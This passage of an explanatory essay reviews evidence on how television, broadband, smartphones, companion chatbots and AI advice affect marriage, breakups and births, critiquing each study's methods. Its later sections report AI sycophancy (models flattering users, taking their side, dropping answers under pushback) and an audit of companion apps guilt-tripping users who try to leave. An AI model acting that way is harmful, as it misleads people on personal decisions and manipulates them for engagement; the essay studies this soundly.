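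A chatbot also has a different position in the multiplier because it can't respond to Anna's baby by having one itself, as Maria may. Its influence belongs among people's "own reasons" in the formula, and only the people around the user can amplify it. On the other hand, friends influence people in different directions, so much of their effect cancels out across a country. The effect of one assistant with a slight lean, talking to millions of people, would not cancel out in the same way.

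Even if their advice were neutral, chatbots could also lower *b* itself if, like evenings of television, they left women hearing less from their sisters. How much this matters depends on whether sisters influence each other through conversation or through practical help, such as prams and babysitting, which chatbots would not affect.

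## Screens and companions that take the place of a partner

Soap operas, popes and sisters seem to affect family life mainly by changing what people want or know. A technology can also affect it without persuading anyone, by taking up people's time or making a partner seem less necessary.

Losing time for a partner and feeling less need for one can happen separately. A student who plays computer games every Saturday night meets fewer people, even if he wants a girlfriend as much as ever. A wife who spends ten minutes telling a chatbot about her day loses almost no time with her husband, but she may feel less need to talk to him. Diaries of how people spend their days can reveal lost time, but researchers mostly have to rely on surveys to learn how much people feel they need a partner.

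### Digital television in Italy

Between 2008 and 2012, Italy switched from analogue to digital television in 16 areas, one after another. Viewers went from seven national channels to many more, including several new ones aimed at women. The order of the areas depended on infrastructure from the 1950s, so local politicians and broadcasters could not choose which places went first. In *The Remote Control of Fertility*, the economist Andrea Caria used the gradual switch as a natural experiment and compared births in about 8,000 municipalities, using a newer method that avoids a flaw in older studies of gradual roll-outs.

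Caria estimates that digital television lowered births by 0.50 per 1,000 inhabitants, from about 8.8. That is about 6%, much like the effects of television in Brazil and East Germany. But the estimate depends a good deal on which municipalities he compares:

| Municipalities | Change in births per 1,000 inhabitants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.50 | −0.88 to −0.12 |
| More densely populated half | −0.94 | −1.53 to −0.35 |
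| Less densely populated half | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Higher-income half | −0.16 | −0.65 to +0.33 |
| Lower-income half | −0.24 | −0.57 to +0.09 |

The drop was largest in densely populated places and also large where the centre-left did well in elections. Caria suggests that people there were already more inclined to put off having children, so the new programmes could sway them more easily.

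The results by income cast doubt on the overall estimate. When Caria compares richer places only with each other, and poorer places only with each other, each estimate is less than half the overall one. The same happens when he divides municipalities by women's employment. Part of the 0.50 may therefore come from births in richer and poorer parts of Italy moving apart during a severe recession. These separate estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be chance. But the effect Caria finds for whole provinces is also small. The average number of children per woman fell by 0.019 from 1.35, or 1.4%. A true effect of about 2% would fit these results better than 6%.

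The measured effect had also faded to zero by the third year. Caria thinks that the effect persisted, and that the gap closed because the other areas had switched by then. But his method should compare early areas only with areas that had not yet switched, so a lasting effect should still have been visible. Mothers' average age at childbirth rose by about a month, which suggests some couples were only postponing births.

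People barely watched more television after the switch to digital, which is evidence against the idea that it lowered births by keeping couples busy. In households of childbearing age, viewing rose by 1.4 minutes a day from an average of 167, which could easily be chance. Women's viewing rose by about four minutes. Caria therefore favours the explanation that the new programmes changed ideas about the roles of men and women. After the switch, men in his data did 26 more minutes of housework a week, women did 29 fewer, and slightly more women joined the workforce.

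Total viewing time may be the wrong measure, however, because it doesn't show whether couples watch together. Families also bought more television sets, and the increase was largest among childless couples, at about one extra set for every nine couples. Caria takes the extra sets as a sign that women could now choose their own programmes, but they are equally consistent with couples spending their evenings apart. If a husband watches football in the living room while his wife watches *Modern Family* in the bedroom, they may each watch as much television as before but spend less of the evening together.

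### When faster internet raises births

Communications technology can also raise births. The economists Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella studied the arrival of broadband in Germany, where quirks of the old telephone network left some homes without a fast connection. They found that broadband raised births among highly educated women aged 25 and over. Women with broadband were more likely to work from home or part-time, which presumably made it easier to combine a career with a child. The economists found no clear effect among less educated women, who less often have jobs they can do from home.

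Andriana Bellou found that the spread of broadband in the United States raised marriage rates among people aged 21 to 30, most likely because it gave them more potential partners. Her data mostly predate dating apps, which may work differently. A study of Tinder's spread through American universities, cited in *Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026), found that the app led to more casual sex but not to more long-term relationships.

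In Nigeria, mobile internet seems to have had the opposite effect from broadband in Germany. Gao (2025), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, finds that 3G coverage lowered fertility, mainly through later marriage, later first births and greater use of modern contraception. All three could happen without phones taking up couples' time. A teenager can use a phone to find out where to get contraceptives, a mother can use one to work at home, and a couple can look at their phones instead of talking at dinner, so there is no reason to expect the internet to affect births the same way everywhere.

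### Phones and teenage pregnancy

Nathan Hudson and Hernan Moscoso Boedo, economists at the University of Cincinnati, make the much broader claim that digital technology has led people to replace a few close relationships with many shallow ones, and that this explains a large part of the fall in births since 2007. Americans aged 15 to 24 spent 53 minutes a day socialising in person in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024, while their time on games and computer leisure rose from 36 minutes to 67.

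In one economic model, keeping phones as expensive as they were in 2007 would have prevented 43% of the fall in American fertility. That number is not independent evidence, because the model was fitted to the same decline it is meant to explain. The model also gets the timing wrong, predicting a 17% fall in the average fertility of rich countries by 2019, when the actual fall was 11%.

Their evidence on teenagers is better. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, start from the idea that teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. They write the choice between meeting in person and being on the phone like this:

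value of meeting in person = α × (1 − m) + θ

value of being on the phone = β + δ × m − p

Here *m* is the share of friends who are on their phones, *p* is the price of a phone and θ is how much a teenager likes company. β is the basic usefulness of a phone, and α and δ measure how much it matters that friends are in the same place, in person or online.

With Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's illustrative values (α = 1, β = 1.5 and δ = 2), a teenager with θ = 0 will choose a phone priced at 2.5 once two thirds of her friends have done so. If the price falls to 1.5, one third is enough. A steady fall in price can therefore cause a sudden switch to phones, after which even teenagers who would rather meet in person have few people to meet. The social multiplier formula breaks down in this case because each teenager who switches to the phone leads more than one other to do the same.

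Less unsupervised time together would mean fewer accidental pregnancies. This is consistent with the 70% fall in the pregnancy rate among American girls aged 15 to 17 between 2007 and 2020. The share of pregnancies ending in abortion hardly changed, so the drop in births came from fewer conceptions.

To find out whether phones were the cause, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo needed places that had less coverage for reasons unrelated to teenage pregnancy. They used rugged land, where it is expensive to lay cables and build phone masts. In 3,084 American counties, they predicted coverage from the ruggedness of the land, then checked whether predicted coverage was related to the fall in births at ages 15 to 19 from 2003 to 2018. They estimate that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage, averaged over the 2010s, made the fall 9.8 log points larger, which means the birth rate ended up about 9% lower than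 it would have been otherwise. For home broadband, the estimate was 18.9 log points.

### Can mountains affect births in other ways?

The method uses terrain as an instrument for digital coverage, so it works only if terrain affects teenage births through that coverage and nothing else. This is a strong assumption, since Hudson and Moscoso Boedo show that rugged counties have lower incomes than other counties in the same state, even after adjusting for education and ethnic make-up. When they also adjust for income, the 4G estimate shrinks by about 65% and the broadband estimate by 54%.

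They argue that adjusting for income is a mistake, because if good coverage makes a county richer, and greater wealth then lowers teenage births, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. This is a fair point, but they also accept that hills made roads and other infrastructure expensive long before broadband existed. Many mountain counties were poor in 1980. If teenage births fell more slowly in poor counties for any other reason, the difference would appear in the terrain method as an effect of phones. They adjust for each county's birth rate in 2003, but this doesn't account for differences in how those rates were already changing.

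Access to contraception is another possible explanation. The share of American teenagers using long-acting methods such as implants rose from under 1% before 2007 to 5% or 6% by 2015, and teenagers in rugged counties may live far from a clinic that fits them. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo compare counties within states, which removes differences in state policy but not in distance to a clinic. They argue that the decline began before these methods spread. They also found that the decline accelerated similarly in England and Wales, where contraception is free, and that 4G coverage had a similar effect there. This makes contraception unlikely to explain the whole decline, though it may still explain part of the difference between flat and rugged counties.

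They also ran a test that doesn't use terrain at all, comparing each county with itself as coverage improved. The table gives the change in teenage births for 10 more percentage points of coverage:

| | Between counties, using terrain, 2003–2018 | Within counties, over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 4G coverage | −9.8% | −0.07% |
| Home broadband | −18.9% | −0.83% |

The terrain estimate for 4G is 140 times the within-county estimate. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo say that the two methods measure different things, and some gap is to be expected. If phones changed teenage life across the whole country at once, comparing counties that got 4G slightly earlier with those that got it slightly later would miss most of the effect. But it is hard to explain a factor of 140 that way. Broadband penetration rose by about 55 percentage points over the period. The within-county estimate implies that this rise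 lowered teenage births by 4.6%, while the terrain estimate implies about 65%, or nearly the whole decline. The true effect is probably much closer to 4.6%, since 65% would leave almost no room for contraception, schooling or other causes.

### Adults and marriage

Teenage births are also a poor guide to whether technology replaces a spouse, because most were unintended. The terrain method fails for older women because the public birth data omit the names of smaller counties, and terrain hardly affected coverage in the larger ones.

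A simpler comparison of 520 large counties found that women living with 10 percentage points more broadband in their county at ages 18 to 25 had about 1% fewer births at ages 20 to 24 and 0.65% fewer at 25 to 29, with no drop at 30 to 34. However, more broadband at ages 25 to 32 was associated with more births among women in their late twenties, probably because women in well-connected cities have children later. That difference between places could also distort the other results.

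Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use terrain again to study marriage. They estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowers the share of women who have ever married by 34 percentage points, which is too large to be right. Average coverage at those ages rose from zero for women born in 1985 to 93% for women born in 1995, so 4G alone should have lowered the share by about 32 points between the two groups. But the share of all Americans aged 25 to 44 who were married fell by only 10 points between 2003 and 2024, from 64% to 54%. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain why the predicted fall is three times the actual one.

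Leaving out Appalachia or the counties where doctors prescribed the most opioids changes the estimate little, and adjusting for education levels in 2000 doesn't change it at all. But the estimate is no longer statistically significant after a further adjustment for poverty in 2000, which 4G could not have affected. Terrain and poverty in 2000 overlap so much that their effects can't be separated with these data.

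Even if phones keep people single, this can't be the main cause of falling births everywhere. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that 70% of the American decline in children per adult reflects a smaller share of people being married, and the rest married people having fewer children. But they also cite research that found about three quarters of the fall in first births in Finland came from couples who were already together.

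### The first iPhones

In a second American study, *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) estimate how the iPhone affected births. From June 2007 to February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only to customers of the phone company AT&T, whose fast network didn't reach large parts of the country. Myers and Hooper compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%. They estimate that access to the iPhone lowered births by 4.5% to 8.0% at ages 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% at ages 20 to 24, with smaller drops among older women. By their estimate, the iPhone explains a third to a half of the fall in American births from 2007 to 2011.

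AT&T built its network where the customers were. Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, points out that the covered counties' population was 66% urban, compared with 28% in the others, and that household incomes were about $74,000, compared with $56,300. Myers and Hooper gave more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones, but so few were similar that one of their two comparisons effectively rests on 77 counties. The iPhone also arrived just before the worst recession since the Second World War. If the housing crash hit urban counties harder, it could have lowered births there at the same time.

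Their best answer is a placebo test. The rival networks Verizon and Sprint did not sell the iPhone until 2011, and before then, counties with good Verizon or Sprint coverage showed no comparable drop in births. Those companies presumably also preferred rich and crowded places, so the result counts against the idea that such places simply had a worse recession. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures. If it does, the study is probably measuring the effects of the recession.

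The size of the effect is still hard to believe. Dowd notes that only 12% or 13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011, at the end of the period. If iPhones affected only their owners, those owners would have to have had between a quarter and a half fewer children to lower all births by 3.2% to 6.6%. Ownership must have been higher in the covered counties, and a phone might also have changed how its owner's friends spent their evenings. But Instagram appeared only in October 2010, and the first iPhones were too slow for streaming video. Smartphones may well have reduced births since then, once they could do far more and nearly everyone had one, but by that time no large group without them was left to serve as a comparison.

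### Romantic chatbots in existing relationships

Companion chatbots imitate a partner, whereas phones and television can only crowd one out. The most relevant survey, *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Two organisations that promote marriage, the Institute for Family Studies and Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, published it. About 15% of respondents, including 17% of those who were married and 13% of those who were dating, said they often chatted with an AI that acted as a committed romantic partner. Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it.

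The 15% is probably too high. In the Elon University survey, only about 2% of all online adults had used AI for romantic chat in the previous six months. Young people use it more, but the gap is suspiciously large. A Gallup survey cited by Willoughby and colleagues found that 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

Their own respondents came from a commercial online panel, where some people click through questions quickly to earn a reward. Careless answers inflate estimates of rare behaviour the most, because most people don't do it and any of them can tick "yes" by mistake. The researchers used trick questions to catch careless respondents, but the sample still looks odd. For example, 15% described themselves as completely or mostly homosexual, well above the share in most national surveys.

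The results on relationships are also mixed. *Simulated Soulmates*, an Institute for Family Studies article by three of the researchers, reports that regular users were 46% less likely to be in a stable relationship and 40% less likely to communicate well with their partner, but were more satisfied with the relationship. If the 46% is a reduction in odds, as is usual in such models, then a stability rate of 80% among other couples would mean a rate of about 68% among regular users.

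The survey questioned everyone once, so it can't show whether the chatbot use or the relationship trouble came first. A man may start talking to an AI because his girlfriend is about to leave him. Restless people may also be more likely both to try a romantic chatbot and to think about leaving their partner. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of cause is unclear, but they write in a summary heading that secret soulmates "decrease the stability of real-life relationships".

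The article suggests that chatbots soothe people's frustrations while weakening their commitment, which would explain why users report more satisfying but less stable relationships. This is possible, but careless answering could produce the same combination. Someone who tends to pick the highest option would report frequent AI use and high satisfaction, and would also appear to have an unstable relationship if the stability questions asked how often the couple had problems. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer throughout, which would catch only the most obvious cases.

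An earlier Wheatley Institute survey, *Counterfeit Connections*, reports that people who use romantic AI are lonelier and have a higher risk of depression. Like Gallup's study of young people, it leaves open the direction of cause.

### What happened in randomised trials

In a trial, researchers decide who uses the chatbot, so they can separate its effects from the reasons people choose to use one. The trials so far have been short, and none has measured whether anyone found or lost a partner.

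*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend about ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends, but the study did not randomly assign that perception, so it may not have caused the difference.

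There was little sign of addiction either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after a 21-day trial of this design, a follow-up found the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. This is good evidence that brief use of a companion isn't addictive for the average person. The evidence is weaker for people who seek one out, who are also the people who might give up on dating. Participants chatted for about three and a half hours each over the whole trial, and a devoted user can do that in one evening.

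*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a larger, four-week trial that randomly varied whether people used text or voice and whether they talked about personal matters. By the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with real people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

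People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend, so this part of the study is not an experiment. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made a woman lonelier and led her to talk to the chatbot more.

### Replacement

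Alice Evans, the social scientist who writes The Great Gender Divergence, has argued that fewer couples form because online entertainment is now good enough to compete with going out and meeting people. A companion chatbot competes more directly. It is available at any hour, doesn't sulk and can recall earlier conversations. Of the regular users whom Willoughby and colleagues surveyed, at least half wished that their partner behaved more like the AI (50% in the paper's summary, 60% in its main text). Over half of users also said that they turned to AI to replace particular human relationships.

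Companies also have reason to keep people talking. An audit described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps emotionally manipulated users who tried to say goodbye, for instance by making them feel guilty, and that this made users stay longer.

A chatbot can replace only part of a partner. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo distinguish what digital technology can supply, such as validation, company and stimulation, from what it can't, such as touch, practical help, shared risk and children. Someone who mainly wants company may find a chatbot enough. Someone who wants a family still has to find a human partner, though she may start looking later if a chatbot keeps her from being lonely. This would delay her having a family rather than prevent it, unless she waited too long.

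The evidence for replacement is therefore mostly indirect. Smartphone studies make it plausible that screens reduce time with other people, and surveys show that some users prefer the chatbot in certain ways. No study has yet shown that people who would otherwise have found a partner stayed single because of companions.

### Practice and relief

Others expect companions to help people meet. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes them as possible "training wheels" for dealing with people. The best example is Noora, a Stanford University chatbot for practising conversation. Autistic adults who trained with it became better at responding with empathy, and the improvement carried over to conversations with people. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to commercial companions, which are built to be good company rather than to teach a skill. Responding with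 empathy is also a different skill from asking someone out.

Companions may be poor practice for the harder parts of a relationship. They tend to agree with their users, which the head of the companion app Nomi.AI told Axios is the hardest problem in the field. After a year with an AI girlfriend that never objects to anything, a man may be more confident on a first date but worse at handling an argument. But in the *Secret Soulmates* survey, 68% of users with partners believed that romantic AI improved their real relationships, although people are not very reliable judges of this.

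Relieving loneliness could make people either more or less likely to go out and meet others. A very lonely person may be too anxious or low to go out, and a chatbot might help her recover enough to try. But loneliness also drives people to seek company, so if a chatbot eases it, some people will stay at home. In the four-week trial, loneliness and socialising both fell, as one would expect if people had less reason to go out, but the changes were tiny and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

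Some products try to push users towards other people. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, reminds its owners to contact friends and family. Its maker says people interact with it about 50 times a day, which gives it many chances to remind them, but that figure doesn't show how often they act on the reminders.

Which forecast proves right probably depends on who uses the companions. An 80-year-old widower who talks to a robot was unlikely to remarry, and a shy 35-year-old man who has not had a date in ten years may lose little and gain some confidence. The effect on marriage and birth rates depends most on people in their twenties and thirties who would otherwise have found a partner within a few years. A companion that keeps them content at home could reduce births more than one that comforts many more people who would have stayed single anyway.

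## What assistants advise, and whether people act on it

Companion chatbots may affect couples by competing with a partner, but assistants are more likely to affect them by giving advice on questions such as whether to move in with a boyfriend or leave a wife. This advice can change the number of marriages, divorces or births in a country only if it tends to favor the same choice across many users, and people follow it when they would otherwise have chosen differently. Most of the evidence on both points comes from smaller decisions.

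### Questions about leaving and about having children

Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, tested five language models (the systems behind assistants) on 100 questions about major decisions. Twenty questions were about ending a relationship, twenty were about having children, and the rest were about jobs, moving and investments. None were about whether to marry.

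The questions ranged from clear cases to dilemmas. In one, a partner constantly humiliated the user. In another, the user believed that a child would bring great joy and asked, "Should I start trying now?" GPT-4o, one of the models in the test, rated each reply's safety. Safe replies asked questions, offered several ways of looking at the problem or gave information, while unsafe ones prescribed a single course of action or encouraged something harmful.

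| Model | Safe replies on breakups | Safe replies on having children | Replies on any subject that asked no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81% | 95% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 88% | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 100% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 100% | 9% |

These scores don't show whether the advice leaned for or against having children, because a model could score 100% by calmly listing the drawbacks of having a baby every time. Claude often lost points on breakups for telling people to leave clearly abusive partners, as many friends would, so its low score there is less alarming than it looks. The three highest-scoring models were all made by OpenAI, and one of them was the judge.

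A second experiment gives better evidence about the direction of the advice. The models chose an answer between "yes" and "no", and the researchers then pressed them to change it. Most models moved towards "yes" when the user wanted to go ahead and asked them to agree, and almost all moved towards "no" when the user didn't want to go ahead. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time in that second case. Demands for a clear decision also moved answers towards "no" more often than towards "yes". Only o4-mini mostly kept to its first answer.

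If assistants do lean towards no, they could lower both divorces and births, because they would tend to advise against breaking up and against having a baby, at least for now. But these results combine all five subjects, so it isn't clear that the lean exists for breakups or children in particular. All five models are also old by now.

### When the user is upset

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more carefully, though on other decisions. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, they gave six commercial models three situations in which caution was sensible: quitting a job to write full-time, borrowing to expand an online shop, and emigrating to study. The would-be writer, for example, had about 500 followers and earned about $75 a month from essays.

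Each situation came in three versions. The first gave all the facts in a single message, the second spread them over several, and the third did the same but added burnout, loneliness and desperation. The user then announced the decision, asked whether it was a good choice, and objected to any discouragement. A separate run of one of the models scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how strongly it endorsed the plan.

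Average endorsement was 12 for the single message, 19 for the longer conversation and 32 for the emotional one. The increase from 19 to 32 was statistically significant, and five of the six models showed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to 48 and GPT-5.5 from 8 to 21. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 10 to 7, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Emotional wording made most models more willing to endorse a rash plan, but only one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ended up above the midpoint of the scale. The exact scores are uncertain, because two people who rated a sample of the replies scored them about 24 points higher than the automated judge did. The effect of the wording is more reliable, because a second automated judge found nearly the same difference.

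People who ask about leaving a husband or wife are often upset, so the same shift might occur there. It would be harder to call it a mistake, because years of loneliness in a marriage are a serious reason to leave it, while loneliness has no bearing on whether an online shop will make money. Even in the writer's case, the emotional version arguably contained new facts, since burnout is a reason to change jobs. A fair test on marriage would need cases where the user was upset about something unrelated to the spouse, such as a bereavement or a bad month at work.

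### Taking the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user. It arises partly because developers train models using people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate replies higher when the replies agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the main study of sycophancy in personal advice. The researchers tested 11 models on three collections of text. The first was 3,027 general requests for advice. People had endorsed what the asker did or planned in 39% of these cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had decided that every one of these posters did, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.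 The third was a set of statements about deceit, illegality and other harm, and the models endorsed 47% of the actions described.

News reports usually say that, overall, models affirm users 49% more often than people do. That number appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

Two details make the result less dramatic. The rates for general advice count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up just 885 of the typical model's 3,027 replies, or 29%. On the Reddit posts, the human rate is 0% because the researchers picked posts on which voters had condemned the poster. A new group of readers would sometimes have disagreed with that verdict, though surely not half the time.

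Myra Cheng, who led the study, told Fortune (2026) that the idea came from people around the team who used AI for relationship advice and were "sometimes being misled by how it tends to take your side". The researchers tested the effects of this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship as willingness to apologise, take the initiative or change one's own behaviour.

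| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right, after sycophantic replies | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real past conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and wanted to use that model again. Whether they thought a person or a machine had written the reply made no significant difference to the two outcomes in the table, and neither did a warm tone. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a plausible explanation: the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often.

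The 10% figure is the most relevant to real couples because those participants had something at stake. But it measures intentions stated just after a chat, and the Pope's visit to Brazil changed intentions far more than it changed births.

The experiments also compared one kind of AI reply with another, so they can't show whether people who consult an assistant end up less willing to apologise than people who ask a friend or nobody. The human advisers in the first part of the study were strangers on Reddit, who had no reason to spare anyone's feelings and probably take a person's side less often than a close friend would.

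### One partner's account

Even a model that did not tend to flatter users would have only one partner's version of events. If a husband describes his wife's shouting but leaves out what he said just before it, a reasonable reader would sympathise with him. An assistant cannot ask the wife, as a marriage counsellor can, but it can ask the husband what she would say. In the 2025 audit, however, GPT-4o asked no questions in 42% of its replies.

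Both partners can also consult an assistant separately, and both may find support. Suppose each has a 50% chance of apologising after a row, regardless of what the other does, so that neither apologises in 25% of rows. If sycophantic advice lowers each partner's chance by a tenth, to 45%, neither apologises in about 30% of rows, which is an increase of about a fifth. The effect on couples is then proportionally larger than the effect on each person, assuming that the drop in stated willingness carries over to what people do.

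Sycophancy doesn't inherently favour divorce, because a wife who wants to save her marriage will probably find support for that too. But it may still lead to more action overall, since people who can't decide usually carry on as they are. Encouragement therefore changes little for someone who half wants to stay married, but it could lead someone who half wants to leave, or to have a baby, to do so. Any general tendency of assistants to advise against acting would work in the opposite direction, and it's unclear which effect is stronger in real conversations.

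### Verdicts and reassurance

Many people ask an assistant what a partner's message meant, or whether they were unreasonable last night, without ever asking outright whether to leave the relationship. *LLMs as Oracles*, a later paper by Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), separates requests for a verdict, such as "Does this text mean that she is upset?", from requests for help in thinking, such as asking for several ways to read the text.

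In two public collections of conversations, people wanted a verdict in over 90% of personal questions about understanding someone or judging right and wrong, but in only about 45% of those about choosing what to do. Assistants may therefore influence a marriage more through months of small interpretations than through a final recommendation. If a woman pastes in her husband's messages every week and the assistant keeps describing them as cold, she may have decided to leave before she asks whether she should.

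Requests for verdicts also seem to be growing. The researchers analysed about 141,000 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's subjective personal questions, the odds of a request for a verdict rose by 40% a year, which would raise a share of 50% to about 58% in one year. The yearly number of such requests per person more than doubled, mostly because people used AI more. These requests stayed at about the same share of everything people typed.

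The study accepted only people who regularly use AI for personal matters, so its participants aren't typical. The larger of the public collections showed no overall trend, but it covers only about a year and ends in May 2024. A separate analysis in *LLMs as Oracles* found that people who had been using sycophantic or biased models asked for verdicts more often. If that finding holds, sycophancy could increase an assistant's influence by making people consult it more often, as well as by affecting each answer.

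An assistant can also comfort the user without answering the question. To measure this, Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, wrote 230 scenarios and gave them to 18 models. Raters ignored the purely supportive sentences in each reply and checked whether an answer remained. Ariel and Laban focused mainly on scenarios where a good answer had to mention an awkward fact. In these scenarios, 14.1% of replies to relationship questions and 11.9% of replies to parenting questions failed this test.

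Leaving out awkward facts could affect how many children people have. Suppose a woman of 41 says she wants two children and plans to start trying in three years. If an assistant kindly tells her that everyone has their own timeline, but doesn't mention how quickly the chance of pregnancy falls at that age, she may have fewer children than she wants. The best models now rarely make this mistake. Across all subjects, six of the seven leading models made it in fewer than 1% of scenarios with an awkward fact, while GPT-4o made it in 17%. Leading models now more often make the opposite mistake, offering unwanted solutions in about 8% of cases where the user only wanted sympathy.

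### The British trial

The most useful trial of whether people act on such advice also used GPT-4o. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with 2,302 people chosen to resemble the British population. The researchers asked each person to choose health, careers or relationships as a subject, then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation. Eight groups discussed the chosen subject, and the ninth, the control, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies.

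The eight advice groups differed in the instructions given to the model. Some instructions added guidance on safety, some asked for concrete steps, and some included the person's answers to earlier questionnaires. A filter replaced any reply that looked harmful, which happened for only 22 people.

Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back. Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% reported that they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% did. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other instructions made no reliable difference. For relationships in particular the rate was 70.5%, between health at 73.0% and careers at 64.8%. (All three are below 75.6%, so they must come from a somewhat different set of people.)

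The researchers found no reliable link between the stakes of advice and whether people followed it. An automated grader judged the stakes from how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advised step was. The estimate leaned towards less compliance at higher stakes, and its uncertainty range only just included zero. Some accounts of the trial nonetheless conclude that people are just as willing to follow advice with serious consequences. The seriousness of the problem itself mattered more. People followed advice most often on moderately severe problems and least often on the most severe ones, where 62% still did.

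We can learn little about divorce from these results, because hardly anyone received advice about a decision that serious. The researchers describe most of the conversations as relatively low-stakes, as one would expect from a random sample of the public on an ordinary day. They left the seven people with "very high" stakes out of a chart because there were so few.

The advice didn't make people happier. Right after the chat, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. Perhaps those who already felt better were more willing to try things.

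### Following advice without being changed by it

It would be a mistake to read the 75.6% as the share of people whose lives AI redirected. An effect on decisions is the difference between two quantities:

effect = share who take the step after the advice − share who would have taken it without the advice

The trial measured whether people followed the advice, but not whether they acted because of it. If GPT-4o suggested that a man talk to his wife about money and he did, he followed the advice, but he may have been planning to do it anyway. The hobby group doesn't show how many people would have acted without the advice, because its 59.5% refers to suggestions about hobbies. The trial would have needed a group of people with relationship problems who had no conversation about them, and both groups would have had to answer questions about the same steps.

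Sycophancy makes this worse. If a model recommends what it infers users already want to do, they will usually follow its advice, but the advice will change almost nothing. In the trial, people followed advice more often when the model flattered them more, though overall sycophancy had no clear relationship with compliance. People were also more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is some evidence that they weren't just doing what they had already planned.

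Participants also knew what the study was about, and saying they had followed the advice was the polite answer. Some of the 59.5% who reported following advice from a chat about their hobbies probably exaggerated.

The size of the steps matters most. People can easily follow advice to listen more, plan an evening together or set a boundary within three weeks. Separating in that time is harder, and separation is also rare. If one married person in a hundred separates each year, about 23 of 2,302 married people would separate in a year, and only one or two in three weeks. This trial would not have shown an effect even if the advice had doubled the rate of separation.

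The trial is good evidence that ordinary people take an assistant's suggestions seriously after one short conversation, but it does not estimate how many marriages or births such conversations change.

### A week of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer Google DeepMind trial that focused on relationships. On five days, 992 people talked to a model for 15 to 20 minutes about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. They became slightly more willing to take the advice each day. On the first day, people whose model was instructed to personalise its replies were less receptive than the others, which contrasts with the British result. However, participants in the British trial were asked weeks later what they had done, while those in this trial were asked straight after the chat.

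More importantly, after the five days, participants in two of the three groups had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose model had been given their answers to a long questionnaire. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so something else could have caused the decline. If the AI did cause it, some users would be replacing advice from people they know, such as a sister, and the assistant's advice should be compared with theirs. An assistant that agrees a little too readily would then do harm only if its advice were worse than the advice it replaced.

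Researchers have run more trials on political persuasion by chatbots, but getting someone to change a stated opinion is very different from getting them to end a marriage.

### What users report

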